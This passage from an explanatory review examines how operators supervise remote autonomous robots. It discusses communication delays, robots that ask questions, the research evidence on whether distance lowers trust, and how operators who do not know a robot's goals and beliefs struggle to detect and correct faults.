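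On Mars the signal's travel time matters much more. When the planets are far apart, a rover's report takes 20 minutes to arrive, and a rover driving at 4 centimetres per second covers 48 metres in that time. It covers another 48 metres before an immediate order to stop can reach it. But because the rover is so slow, the error in its position on the screen when the report arrives is only about half the underwater vehicle's error at the end of an ordinary one-minute wait.

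Rahmati and colleagues propose saving capacity by having the vehicle and the control centre stay silent as long as each can predict what the other will do, and transmit when something unpredictable happens. Silence then means that all is going as predicted, unless the vehicle's modem is broken, so the operator also needs something like a scheduled check-in to tell the two cases apart.

Much shorter delays affect people who steer a robot directly. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of ten people controlling a mobile robot with delays of up to half a second. Several measures first changed significantly at 100 to 200 milliseconds and levelled off above 400. Chen and colleagues take the plateau to mean that participants had no more mental resources to commit, but ten people is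 a small sample for that conclusion. The thresholds apply to steering, where each correction depends on seeing the result of the last, and half a second hardly matters to an operator who approves a plan and then monitors it.

### No pointing, interrupting or trying things out

A remote operator needs a name or position to refer to a valve, while a person beside the robot can point and say "that one." The MIRIAM chat interface recognises names from the mission plan, such as "auv1", and can interpret "What about vehicle1?" as a follow-up to a question about another vehicle's battery. An unexpected shape on the seabed may have no name in the plan, which makes it harder to ask about.

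Interrupting the robot is just as difficult, because the operator may notice the problem late and the order to stop takes time to arrive. If the link is down, the order doesn't arrive at all.

People also learn about machines by experimenting with them. Someone near a robot can test whether it detects a glass door by driving it toward the door and watching. A remote operator may wait several minutes for the result of one such test, and may risk damaging an expensive vehicle.

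In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) tested a proxy that stood in for the real robot and gave users feedback on a plan before the robot carried it out. Users with the proxy performed better on an exploration task and formed more accurate mental models of the robot's capabilities. So before the robot moves, users can learn some of what they would normally learn through trial and error.

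### Questions that keep the operator informed

Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines and NASA have tried to make up for lost contact by having robots ask questions. In what they call performative autonomy, a robot acts less autonomous than it is. It asks for advice it has no apparent need for, so that the operator has to consider the robot's situation to answer.

*I Need Your Help... or Do I?* (Roy, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea online with 264 people. For eight minutes, participants watched a simulated robot carry cargo through the space station while they did a separate task with numbers. Every 80 seconds the robot found a storage berth blocked. Depending on the group, it solved the problem silently, asked the participant to confirm its solution, or asked them to choose between solutions. The screen occasionally went blank and participants had to say which of three berths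 was blocked, which tested their situation awareness.

Participants with the silent robot scored 44%, when guessing would have given 33%. Those with the robot that asked for confirmation scored 60%, and those with the one that offered a choice scored 62%. The questions did not increase participants' reported workload. However, Roy and colleagues did not test a robot that only announced what it was doing, so receiving a message may have helped as much as having to answer it.

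A second experiment, with 318 people, used a robot that often misjudged which berth was blocked or where to put the cargo. This time the robot's questions brought no overall benefit. Among people with the easiest number task, those asked for confirmation scored 34%, compared with 59% for those with the silent robot. Roy and colleagues suggest that checking someone else's proposal takes extra thought. The question may also have led participants to adopt the robot's mistake. Offering a choice did help people with the hardest number task. They scored 57%, compared with 38% for those with the silent robot.

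Neither experiment included a delay. Sousa Silva and colleagues added one in *Worth the Wait*. Participants played a game in which they cleared a board with resources that a real robot was collecting elsewhere, and they could see the robot over a video link. The robot periodically offered a choice of what to collect next, asked for confirmation or announced its decision. The delay was 0, 5 or 10 seconds and occurred three times in each exchange: while the message travelled, while the robot processed any reply and turned, and before it began collecting again. Each participant played three games, with a different delay and type of message in each. The table gives average results for the 60 people in the analysis.

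| Delay | Time to finish: choice | Confirmation | Announcement | Teammate rating (1–5): choice | Confirmation | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 434 s | 395 s | 376 s | 4.13 | 4.05 | 3.93 |
| 5 s | 556 s | 534 s | 430 s | 4.08 | 3.88 | 3.45 |
| 10 s | 651 s | 589 s | 495 s | 3.83 | 3.10 | 2.33 |

Offering a choice instead of announcing a decision added 58 seconds to the game with no delay and 156 seconds with the longest delay. Participants still preferred having the choice, and their preference grew from 0.2 to 1.5 points as the delay increased. The statistical test of whether delay changed the preference was inconclusive, although the difference at 10 seconds was clear. Workload stayed about the same throughout.

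The questions also gave participants a false idea of the robot. Sousa Silva and colleagues asked participants how necessary their input had been, and the average answer was 4.0 out of 5 for the robot that offered a choice and 2.5 for the one that announced its decisions. But the robot could have decided equally well alone in every game. An operator who stays attentive because of such questions may therefore underestimate what the robot can do.

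*Worth the Wait* did not measure situation awareness, so it could not show whether delay weakened the benefit that Roy and colleagues had found. *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured situation awareness in a similar game, with delays of 0, 15 and 30 seconds. The display of resources disappeared during the game, and participants had to say from memory which resource they had most of. The 76 people in the analysis were right about 88% of the time at every delay. The type of message made no difference either, with scores of 87% to 89%.

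This time the questions increased workload. With a delay of 30 seconds, participants rated their workload at about 50 when the robot asked questions and 37 when it made announcements. The extra workload could matter in harder tasks, since *Collabor-Action!* (Bezerra, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that workload affects situation awareness. Trust ratings also fell somewhat at the longest delay.

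The researchers offer two reasons why awareness stayed so high. Their robot sent messages every 50 seconds, about twice as often as they say Roy and colleagues' robot did. Their participants could also always see the video and the resource display, while Roy and colleagues' participants had to switch between windows. Scores were already near 90%, so questions could not raise them much. The test also covered quantities on a display, so participants could pass it without knowing why the robot had made a decision or what it would do next.

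### Distance or information?

A remote operator can also have information that a bystander lacks. Someone on a pier may see an underwater vehicle turn, if the water is clear enough, but can't see its list of objectives, battery level or sonar images. In Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' study, participants watched a map that included the vehicle's predicted path. An operator can also replay the log of an event that a bystander missed by looking away.

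This suggests that many of an operator's difficulties come from the choice of information to send, and only indirectly from distance. The robot proxy improved mental models without bringing anyone closer to the robot. The 2025 game showed that people can keep track of a task despite a 30-second delay when the display gives them the information they need. Delay can also have causes other than distance. The game's 15-second setting represented a round trip to the Moon, which takes a radio signal under three seconds, so the rest would have to come from things like relays and processing.

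*From Canada to Japan* (2025) tested distance more directly, by comparing a local robot with one that people operated from about 10,000 kilometres away. It found no significant difference in how users perceived the two. But most participants were bachelor's students, and the paper notes that the task may have been too simple to reveal a difference. The result doesn't show that the two experiences are equivalent, let alone that a supervisor with a poor link would understand a robot as well as someone beside it.

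The thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* lists three problems for operators: they cannot supervise the robot directly, bandwidth is limited, and they have a limited technical understanding of the autonomy software. The third problem would remain even if the operator were next to the robot, because standing there wouldn't teach them the rule about GPS fixes.

No interface can show a rock that the robot's sensors missed or make a signal from Mars arrive sooner. But some information stays useful longer. The spiralling vehicle's position is out of date within seconds, while a message such as "surfacing for a GPS fix, then diving to start the survey" stays useful for the whole manoeuvre, and even a slow acoustic link can carry it almost at once.

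## Are remote robots trusted less than robots in the same room?

Research gives mixed support to the claim that people trust remote robots less than robots in the same room. Researchers who design interfaces for remote robots often make this claim, but it goes back to an earlier experiment on whether people do what a humanoid robot asks of them. If the claim is true, operators may distrust a robot merely because it is far away, and designers have a reason to try to raise trust.

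### Where the claim comes from

Hastie and colleagues make the claim three times in their 2019 paper. They write that remote robots are "generally trusted less than robots in close-proximity", and later add that trust is harder to establish when robots are out of sight and communication may be intermittent. The only source they cite for this is the 2008 experiment, reported in a conference paper from Yale University.

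The claim also appears in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In a short contribution, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and Hastie state that remote robots typically instil less trust than robots in the same place, and conclude that remote robots' behaviour must therefore be highly transparent. Their source is again the Yale paper.

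Robb and Hastie co-wrote both publications, so the claim's appearance in both does not mean that two groups confirmed it. Neither publication contains an experiment that compares a remote robot with a nearby one, so the evidence they offer for the claim is from the Yale paper.

### Moving books for a robot

In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) studied whether people treat a robot differently as a social partner when it is physically present. Participants worked with Nico, a humanoid robot, on simple tasks that involved moving books. Some had Nico in the room with them, and others saw it on video.

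Each task examined either greetings, cooperation, trust or personal space. The researchers tested trust with an unusual request, and took it as a sign of trust in the robot if participants carried it out.

Participants readily greeted Nico and cooperated with it in both conditions. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to carry out the unusual request and gave it more personal space.

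A journal version in 2011 included a version of the live video with added three-dimensional information to make the robot's gestures unambiguous. A flat picture can make it hard to see what a robot is pointing at, so someone who ignores a request on video may not have understood it. People were still more likely to carry out the request when the robot was in the room, and in a questionnaire they also rated that interaction more positively overall.

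*A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI*, a 2022 review of experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI), reports that 65 adults took part in the two versions. If they were split evenly between the room, the plain video and the augmented video, each group had about 22 people. If half of a group that size carried out the request, the 95% margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. Groups that small can reveal a large difference but can't measure it precisely.

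It is also unclear how much the results reflect trust. A person may carry out a strange request because they trust that the robot has a good reason for it, or because it feels awkward to refuse a robot that is standing there. Personal space is even harder to interpret, since people keep their distance both from things they are wary of and from people they respect. They also don't need to leave room for a robot on a screen, because it can't bump into them.

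Even if carrying out the request did reflect trust, the situation was very different from an operator's.

| | Book-moving experiment | Supervising an underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the instructions | The robot | The operator |
| What the person sees | The robot itself, or live video of it | A symbol on a map, some readings and messages |
| What counts as a sign of trust | Carrying out an unusual request | Leaving the vehicle alone when it does something unusual |
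| What could go wrong | A pointless or embarrassing act | A lost vehicle or a failed mission |

An operator who refuses a robot's odd request may still be willing to let the robot finish its survey, and one who complies may not be. Because the request was unusual, the people who refused it may have had better judgement, so the experiment can't show that more compliance would have been better.

The live video also gave people a much better view of the robot than operators of underwater vehicles get, and the comparison did not involve intermittent communication. The experiment therefore does not directly support Hastie and colleagues' claim that an unreliable link makes trust harder to establish, which may well be true but needs separate evidence.

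### An emergency on an oil rig

Hastie and colleagues also ran their own study to test how the amount of control people have affects their trust. Participants directed remote robots through a robot assistant.

The researchers recruited 25 people on their campus and told them there was an emergency on an oil rig. Participants had three minutes to locate the problem, deal with it and assess the damage, or the rig would have to be evacuated. They did this by talking to Furhat, a social robot with facial expressions and a moving neck, which passed their decisions on to a team of walking, wheeled and flying robots. The researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz technique, in which a hidden person plays part of the robot's role.

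Each participant did the exercise twice, once with high control and once with low control. With high control, they chose which robots to send and where. With low control, the assistant proposed each step, such as sending a particular robot to the east tower, and asked for approval. Half the participants started with high control. Everyone filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire after each run.

The amount of control made no significant difference to trust overall. When the researchers split the participants by which version they had tried first, the groups differed significantly on one item, how often the assistant would make errors. The median answer was 10% of the time for those who started with low control and 20% for those who started with high control. Hastie and colleagues suggest that the assistant had in effect shown the low-control group what a successful mission looks like, so they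 could take over with confidence in the second exercise.

This is weak evidence, even for the effect of control. If 14 items were independent and none of them reflected a real difference, there would still be about a 51% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test of significance:

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

Answers on a trust questionnaire tend to be correlated, which changes the figure, but a single significant item is still not surprising. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's two questionnaires as if they came from two different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. The test ranks all the answers from lowest to highest, and with 25 people the ranks add up to 325, but the reported statistic is 429.5. The abstract reports higher trust "overall", a much broader claim than one item supports.

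The study also can't show whether distance lowers trust, because the robots on the rig were remote in both versions. The item that differed was about the assistant, not the robots doing the work. An operator might trust a friendly assistant to pass on instructions correctly and still doubt that a robot on the rig can put out a fire.

### Presence and embodiment

The Yale experiment compared the same robot in the room and on video. Many other experiments have compared a robot in the room with an animated character on a screen, which changes both physical embodiment (having a real body) and physical presence (having that body in the same room as the person).

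| What the person interacts with | Real body? | Same room? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the room | Yes | Yes |
| The same robot on live video | Yes | No |
| An animated character | No | No |

A difference between the robot in the room and the same robot on video must come from presence or from the limits of the video. A difference between the robot on video and the character is a sign that embodiment matters. If an experiment compares only the robot in the room and the character, any of these factors could explain a difference.

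The first experiment in Kidd and Breazeal's *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004) doesn't separate the effect of having a physical body from the effect of being in the same room. Participants sat at eye level with a robot or an animated character, and the two differed in how engaging people found them and how people perceived them. Kidd and Breazeal were interested in social robots for entertainment, education and health care, and the result is useful to a designer choosing between a robot and a cartoon. But a remote vehicle has a physical body wherever it is, so only the effect of presence is relevant to its operator.

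*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments to separate the effect of a robot being in the room (presence) from the effect of it having a physical body (embodiment). Robots were more persuasive and were perceived more positively when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen, and people performed better with them. But people did not respond differently to a robot on a screen and a virtual character on a screen. Li concluded that presence matters more than embodiment.

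Studies that compare a robot in the room with the same robot on video are the best general support for the idea that something is lost when a robot is not in the room. In one of the more careful studies, Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues had 100 people solve puzzles with occasional advice from a robot tutor. Some received personalised advice from a robot in the room, others received it from the same robot on video, and others only heard its voice. Two more groups received random advice or none. People learned more when the tutor was physically present. The video and voice-only groups allowed the researchers to distinguish the effect of good advice from the effect of having the robot there.

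However, Li assessed the direction of each result qualitatively and did not calculate an average effect size, so a tiny difference in a small study can count as much as a large difference in a big one. Outcomes such as persuasiveness and learning also don't directly measure trust. A pupil may learn more from a robot tutor in the room because it holds their attention better, without trusting it more.

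The same limits apply to the experiments in *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI*. The review lists 14 sets of experiments with between 9 and 7,685 participants. They include the book-moving experiment, the robot tutor, and a 2008 experiment by Kiesler and colleagues in which a humanoid robot called Pearl gathered information from adults in conversation. The review sorts the experiments by what the robot does, such as coaching people, prompting them or answering their questions, and has no category for people supervising a robot.

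The review also groups trust with likeability, intelligence, helpfulness, respect and ease of use in one class of outcomes. A difference in that class could arise because people liked the robot in the room more, even if they trusted it no more than the one on the screen. The review rates publication bias as serious for every class of outcome. If journals prefer experiments that find a difference, published studies will exaggerate how much presence matters.

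### Averages from many experiments

Several meta-analyses have compared robots in the room with substitutes on screens or in virtual reality, but their results do not agree. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to those that measured the effect more precisely.

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch published two of them, both about anthropomorphism, which here means giving robots humanlike features. According to the summary of both in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, the 2021 one found that the effects of anthropomorphism did not differ significantly between physical robots and substitutes. The 2023 one found stronger effects for physical robots on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on questionnaire answers.

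If the second result also held for operators, researchers who relied on questionnaires could miss an effect of distance, because operators might report the same trust in a robot but intervene more often. But the two analyses mainly address whether humanlike design works equally well on a physical robot and on a substitute, and a torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle has few humanlike features to test.

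Esterwood and colleagues compared physical robots and substitutes more directly in 2025. They searched four databases and identified 77 relevant publications, but at most 12 had usable data on any one of the three outcomes they analysed: anthropomorphism (here, how humanlike people found the robot), social presence (how far they experienced it as a real social actor) and engagement (how far they wanted to keep interacting with it). The estimates are correlations, so zero means no average difference between the physical robot and its substitute. The table includes only the studies and participants left after the researchers removed outliers.

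| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.015 | −0.178 to 0.151 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 |

All three intervals include zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant. Esterwood and colleagues do not explain in the main text whether a negative number means that physical robots scored lower or that their substitutes did. That depends on which of the two the researchers coded as the higher value. The table can therefore show only how large a difference might be, not its direction.

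The possible differences are quite large. For two groups of equal size, a correlation $r$ corresponds to a difference of $d$ standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The intervals for social presence and engagement extend to a correlation of 0.41, equivalent to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. With a difference that large, an average person in the higher-scoring group would score above roughly 82% of the other group. The data are compatible with either no difference or an easily noticeable one.

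Esterwood and colleagues nevertheless conclude that substitutes are "viable alternatives" to physical robots, and write that the type of robot does not affect social presence or engagement. To show that two things are equivalent, researchers must first decide the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If they chose correlations between −0.2 and 0.2, anthropomorphism would pass, but social presence and engagement would not. If they chose correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, none of the three would pass.

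The experiments also disagreed, with between 64% and 79% of the variation in their results beyond what chance would explain. The average could therefore be near zero because physical robots did better in some experiments and worse in others. Esterwood and colleagues checked whether it mattered if the substitute was on a screen or in virtual reality, and found no significant effect for either. For social presence on a screen, which is closest to an operator's situation, the estimate was −0.25, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.04.

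The researchers removed three experiments as outliers from the analysis of social presence, including the one with Pearl, but they report that keeping them in did not significantly change the result.

Two other choices limit how well the analysis applies to operators. It excluded telepresence robots, which let a person see and act in another place and have more in common with remote machines than a robot on a video screen does. It also sorted the outcomes in the literature into 16 groups and analysed only three, none of which was trust. Esterwood and colleagues mention that these three outcomes influence trust, but evidence about what may influence trust can't replace a measurement of it.

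The preprint *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* includes trust in its analysis of whether people accept a physical robot more readily than a substitute. It combines 30 studies with 1,944 participants. The average correlation between physical presence and acceptance was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. Even the upper end corresponds to a difference of only about a third of a standard deviation, so a large average effect on acceptance is unlikely.

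Acceptance combines trust, enjoyment, anxiety, attitude, intention to use the robot and several other things. The preprint reports no significant effect on trust, and its estimates for the separate components range from −0.13 to 0.16. This is the most direct evidence so far against a general loss of trust, though an average for trust based on fewer studies is less certain than the average for acceptance overall. The results again varied considerably, and neither the field of application nor the person's role explained the variation.

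The survey by Li and these later analyses contradict each other less than they seem to. Presence may help in some tasks and not in others, and a count of significant results will emphasise the tasks where it helps. The team that published the 2025 analysis has since taken this view. According to *Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026), their new paper in *Science Robotics* proposes asking when, where and for whom virtual robots are valid substitutes, instead of whether they are.

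Lionel Robert and his colleagues suggest that a physical robot may be essential for studying handovers, movement through a shared space and physical risk, while a substitute may be enough for speech and persuasion. "We really do not know yet," says Robert. Persuasion is a doubtful example, because Li found that robots in the room were more persuasive. An operator supervising a vehicle on the seabed does not take objects from it or share a space with it, so if the suggestion is right, some of the strongest reasons for presence to matter do not apply.

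### Why distance might change trust

The averages leave open why presence should affect trust at all. Several explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions about operators.

The first possible explanation is social presence. A robot in the room may feel more like a person, and people may give it some of the trust they would give a person. Hastie and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this explanation. Operators can't easily bond with dozens of distant machines, so a social robot such as Furhat would act as an intermediary. It could use its face to show uncertainty or signal that the operator should take over.

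This explanation requires that being in the room increases social presence and that social presence increases trust. The effect weakens with each step. If being in the room had a correlation of 0.3 with social presence, and social presence had a correlation of 0.4 with trust, the resulting correlation between being in the room and trust would be only 0.12. The 2025 meta-analysis did not establish even the first step. Trust based on a friendly face also has little to do with whether a vehicle's depth sensor works.

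A second explanation is risk. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that researchers often define trust as making oneself vulnerable to another, but overlook the vulnerability. A person next to a heavy robot arm can get hurt, while an operator on shore is physically safe from the vehicle but may be responsible if it sinks or damages a pipeline.

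Distance therefore changes what the person has to lose, and it won't necessarily reduce trust. People might be more willing to let a robot carry on when it can't hit them. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a military robot sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and they did not trust it to work safely in dangerous situations. People close to such a robot have more reason to distrust it.

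A third possibility is that trust depends on how much of the robot's performance people see. People who work beside a robot see it succeed and fail, while a remote operator may hear about only some of what it does. Hancock and colleagues found that trust was most closely related to a robot's performance, including its reliability and its rates of failure and false alarms. The average correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.11 for the environment and 0.09 for characteristics of the person. These figures come from only ten papers.

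In the same analysis, Hancock and colleagues grouped proximity with other attributes of the robot, such as its personality and how humanlike it is. Together, these attributes had a relatively small association with trust. This is consistent with distance mattering less than performance, but the combined result could hide an effect of proximity because it doesn't estimate that effect separately.

They also mention a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for soldiers wounded or killed in action. Bomb-disposal teams use robots so they can stay away from the bomb, yet this team became attached to one that did its job well. This is an anecdote, like the story of SWORD, but it does show that people can value a robot highly while keeping their distance from it.

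A simple calculation shows how incomplete information could affect trust. Suppose two people start out with no idea how reliable a robot is, and regard every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next task will succeed:

$$P(\text{next task succeeds}) = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

| What the robot did | What the nearby person expects after seeing all 20 tasks | What the remote operator expects after 5 reports, all of successes |
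|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 95% | 86% |
| 16 successes and 4 failures | 77% | 86% |

In the first case, the remote operator is less confident in the robot than the person nearby is, which is reasonable because the operator has heard so little. More reports would close the gap, even at the same distance. In the second case, the operator has received only good news, and so trusts the robot more than the person nearby does, and more than they should.

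If trust depends mainly on performance, distance could either lower or raise it. Operators will trust a remote robot less if the link loses reports of routine success, and more if it loses reports of failure. Placing a social robot beside the operator would not correct either effect unless that robot also supplied the missing reports.

Finally, people and robots in the same place can move together. Someone walking beside a rover can match its pace, step aside and notice whether it slows down for them. This gives them a little evidence of how the rover will respond, and may make them feel like part of a team. An operator watching a symbol on a map gets neither benefit. But the argument applies only to jobs in which people would otherwise accompany the robot, and people rarely accompany robots on the seabed, for example. It also overlaps with the argument about visible competence, since someone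 beside a rover sees more of what it does.

### Changing only the distance

To find out whether distance itself lowers trust, researchers would have to change only the robot's distance from the operator and keep the robot, the task and the operator's display the same. None of the experiments described so far did this with people supervising an autonomous robot. *From Canada to Japan*, which compared a local robot with one about 10,000 kilometres away, came closest, but its participants operated the robots themselves.

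The evidence on delay is better. In the 2025 game by Sousa Silva and colleagues, trust ratings fell somewhat at the 30-second delay. The robot was the same each time, so the delay alone may have lowered trust. If so, a slow connection would also lower trust in a nearby robot, and distance would not lower trust if the connection were fast.

An experiment could test this by seating every operator at the same console and separately varying the robot's stated location and the quality of the link. Half the operators would be told that the robot was in the next room, and half that it was a thousand kilometres away. Within each half, some would have a fast link and others a slow one that occasionally dropped messages. If the stated location affected trust even with identical links, distance would matter in itself. If only the quality of the link affected trust, the problem would be the information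 operators received.

An experiment comparing trust in remote robots with trust in robots in the same room would need both a questionnaire and a record of when operators stepped in, because the trust operators report can differ from how they act. It would also need a robot with known faults, to show whether the operators who trusted it less were mistaken or had better judgement.

A study comparing trust in remote robots and robots in the same room would have to be larger than most experiments in this field. It would need about 140 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had 21 experts in their study of explanations. If each operator worked in both conditions and their two ratings were moderately correlated, at 0.5, about 70 operators would be enough, but even that many would be hard to recruit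 from a small profession.

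## How does not knowing the robot's reasons weaken oversight?

To oversee a robot, an operator has to notice that something may be wrong, diagnose the problem, and decide whether and how to intervene. An operator who doesn't know the robot's goals and beliefs can go wrong at each step, and either miss a fault or interrupt a robot that was working correctly.

To notice a problem, the operator needs to know what the robot should be doing, which depends on its goal and plan. An operator who knows that an underwater vehicle should take a GPS fix before the survey will expect it to spiral upwards at that point, and will worry if it doesn't. Without that knowledge, the operator may be alarmed by a normal climb and fail to notice when the vehicle skips it.

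Diagnosis also requires knowing what the robot believes. Suppose a broken sensor makes the vehicle's depth reading 20 metres too deep. The vehicle has the correct goal of reaching its safe depth of 5 metres, but it will climb past that depth to the surface because it still believes it is 20 metres down.

To choose an intervention, the operator has to predict what the robot will do if left alone and how it will carry out a new order. Ordering this vehicle to 10 metres would not make it dive from the surface, because its depth reading is already greater than that and it would try to climb. An operator who knew the reading was wrong would switch the vehicle to another sensor or have a boat collect it.

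### A hundred ascents

In the invented figures used earlier, 90 of every 100 ascents are routine and 10 follow a fault. The two kinds look alike on the map.

| How the operator decides | Faults missed | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 10 | 0 |
| Always intervenes | 0 | 90 |
| Intervenes if the climb starts away from the edge of the survey area | 2 | 18 |
| Follows a status report that flags 8 faults and 9 routine ascents | 2 | 9 |
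| Follows a status report that always reads "routine" | 10 | 0 |

The best policy depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed fault is $k$ times as bad as a needless interruption, then the total harm, measured in needless interruptions, is $10k$ for never intervening, 90 for always intervening, and $2k + 9$ for following the useful report. Following the report does the least harm of the three when $k$ is between about 1.1 and 40. If a missed fault usually meant losing the vehicle, $k$ could be far above 40, and the operator should interrupt every climb even with a fairly good report.

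Even with the useful report, the operator still has to work out whether a flagged ascent is faulty. Of the 17 ascents it flags, 8 are faulty, so a flagged ascent is slightly more likely to be routine. An operator who also knows why the software flagged the ascent can check that reason against the mission plan or another sensor before interrupting the ascent.

The report that always reads "routine" misses the same 10 faults as an operator who never intervenes. But an operator who never intervenes may still know that one ascent in ten is faulty and keep a recovery boat ready, which an operator who believes the report has no reason to do. The report is also right 90% of the time, so there is a 53% chance ($0.9^6$) that the first six reports a new operator sees will all be correct, and the operator may well conclude that the report works.

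### When novices and experts step in

Operators differ in how well they know a robot's habits. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this difference in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or AI but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced.

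Each participant supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The screen showed a growing 3D map, the robot's planned path, its camera images and its status. In every tunnel the robot eventually ran into trouble, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage or at a dead end. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have covered with that waypoint.

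Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They tended to act on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to free itself, and one intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes recovered on its own. Even an expert could intervene too soon. One remarked after a run that the robot would probably have returned to the efficient route without help.

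Experts also placed their waypoints more consistently and pointed the robot away from the trouble. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates noticed that the robot needed help, but they misjudged its capabilities and sent it into a narrow passage that it could not handle. The robot covered significantly more ground with the experts' and intermediates' waypoints than it did alone, but not with the novices' waypoints.

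In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It kept moving normally until late in the run, when it reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants recognised the mistake and corrected it. A robot stuck against a wall is easy to spot, but to notice one driving smoothly the wrong way, a person has to know that its goal is to cover new ground and remember which ground it has covered.

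Novices also rated their confidence highly, at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for intermediates, although eight of the 27 participants did not give a rating. An employer can learn little from a novice's rating about whether that person is ready to supervise alone.

The differences between groups are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The 27 people made 108 interventions, four each, and the analysis appears to treat these as 108 independent results. There were also only five experts. Some of them had used the simulator for years, and everyone saw the same screen, so the study can't show whether experts did better because they understood the robot's reasons or because they were used to the display.

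Afterwards, Jiang and colleagues asked participants how they would like help to begin. Most preferred the robot to ask for it. The paper gives no percentages, but if its statistical test compared the three possible answers with an even split, 16 or 17 of the 27 people must have chosen the most popular answer. The researchers describe the preference as particularly strong among novices, although expertise had no significant effect on it.

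When a robot asks for help, its operator doesn't have to spot the problem first, which suits people who don't know what to look for. But the robot can ask only about problems its software detects. The robot in the third tunnel had no obstacle to report and was following its own plan, so it might never have asked.

### Too little trust and too much

Whether operators step in also depends partly on how much they trust the robot. The engineers John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust does harm when it doesn't match what a machine can do, because people then either don't use abilities it has or rely on abilities it lacks. In the example of the 100 ascents, an operator who never trusted the robot would interrupt it needlessly 90 times, and one who always trusted it would miss 10 faults.

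According to Lee and See, as summarised in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), people develop an appropriate level of trust by understanding a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers made it for. An operator who knows only that the vehicle has completed 50 surveys knows its performance. To judge whether that record applies to a new site where the rules forbid GPS fixes, the operator also needs to know how the vehicle navigates.

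Operators can keep distrusting a robot after it has become more reliable. Chiou and colleagues describe an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which participants could turn a robot's full autonomy on and off. Participants took longer to turn it back on after reliability improved than they had taken to turn it off. An operator who knows that a software update has fixed the fault has a reason to turn it back on sooner.

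The best-known evidence of excessive trust comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

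All 13 people who had seen the robot guide badly later followed it, but with so small a group, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 80%, which would still be high. It is less clear that people followed out of trust, because they may have guessed that the fire was part of the experiment or assumed that someone had placed the robot there for emergencies. In virtual-maze experiments by the same team, people's trust fell sharply after the robot had guided them badly, so people don't always overlook a robot's mistakes.

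The evacuees were also in the same building as the robot and took directions from it, whereas a remote operator is elsewhere and gives the directions. Still, people under time pressure may defer to a machine they have just seen fail, and that possibility also applies to remote supervision. An operator with three minutes to decide about a climbing vehicle may defer to it, particularly if the display gives no reason to doubt the vehicle.

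### Remote help for driverless taxis

Thousands of driverless taxis now depend on people in distant offices for occasional help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run or develop driverless vehicles how these remote assistants work. At Waymo, which has the largest fleet described here, the car's software contacts an assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation. The company told Markey that assistants do not monitor cars and wait for problems. Assistants therefore do only part of an operator's job. The software notices the problem, the assistant helps diagnose it, and the software makes the final decision.

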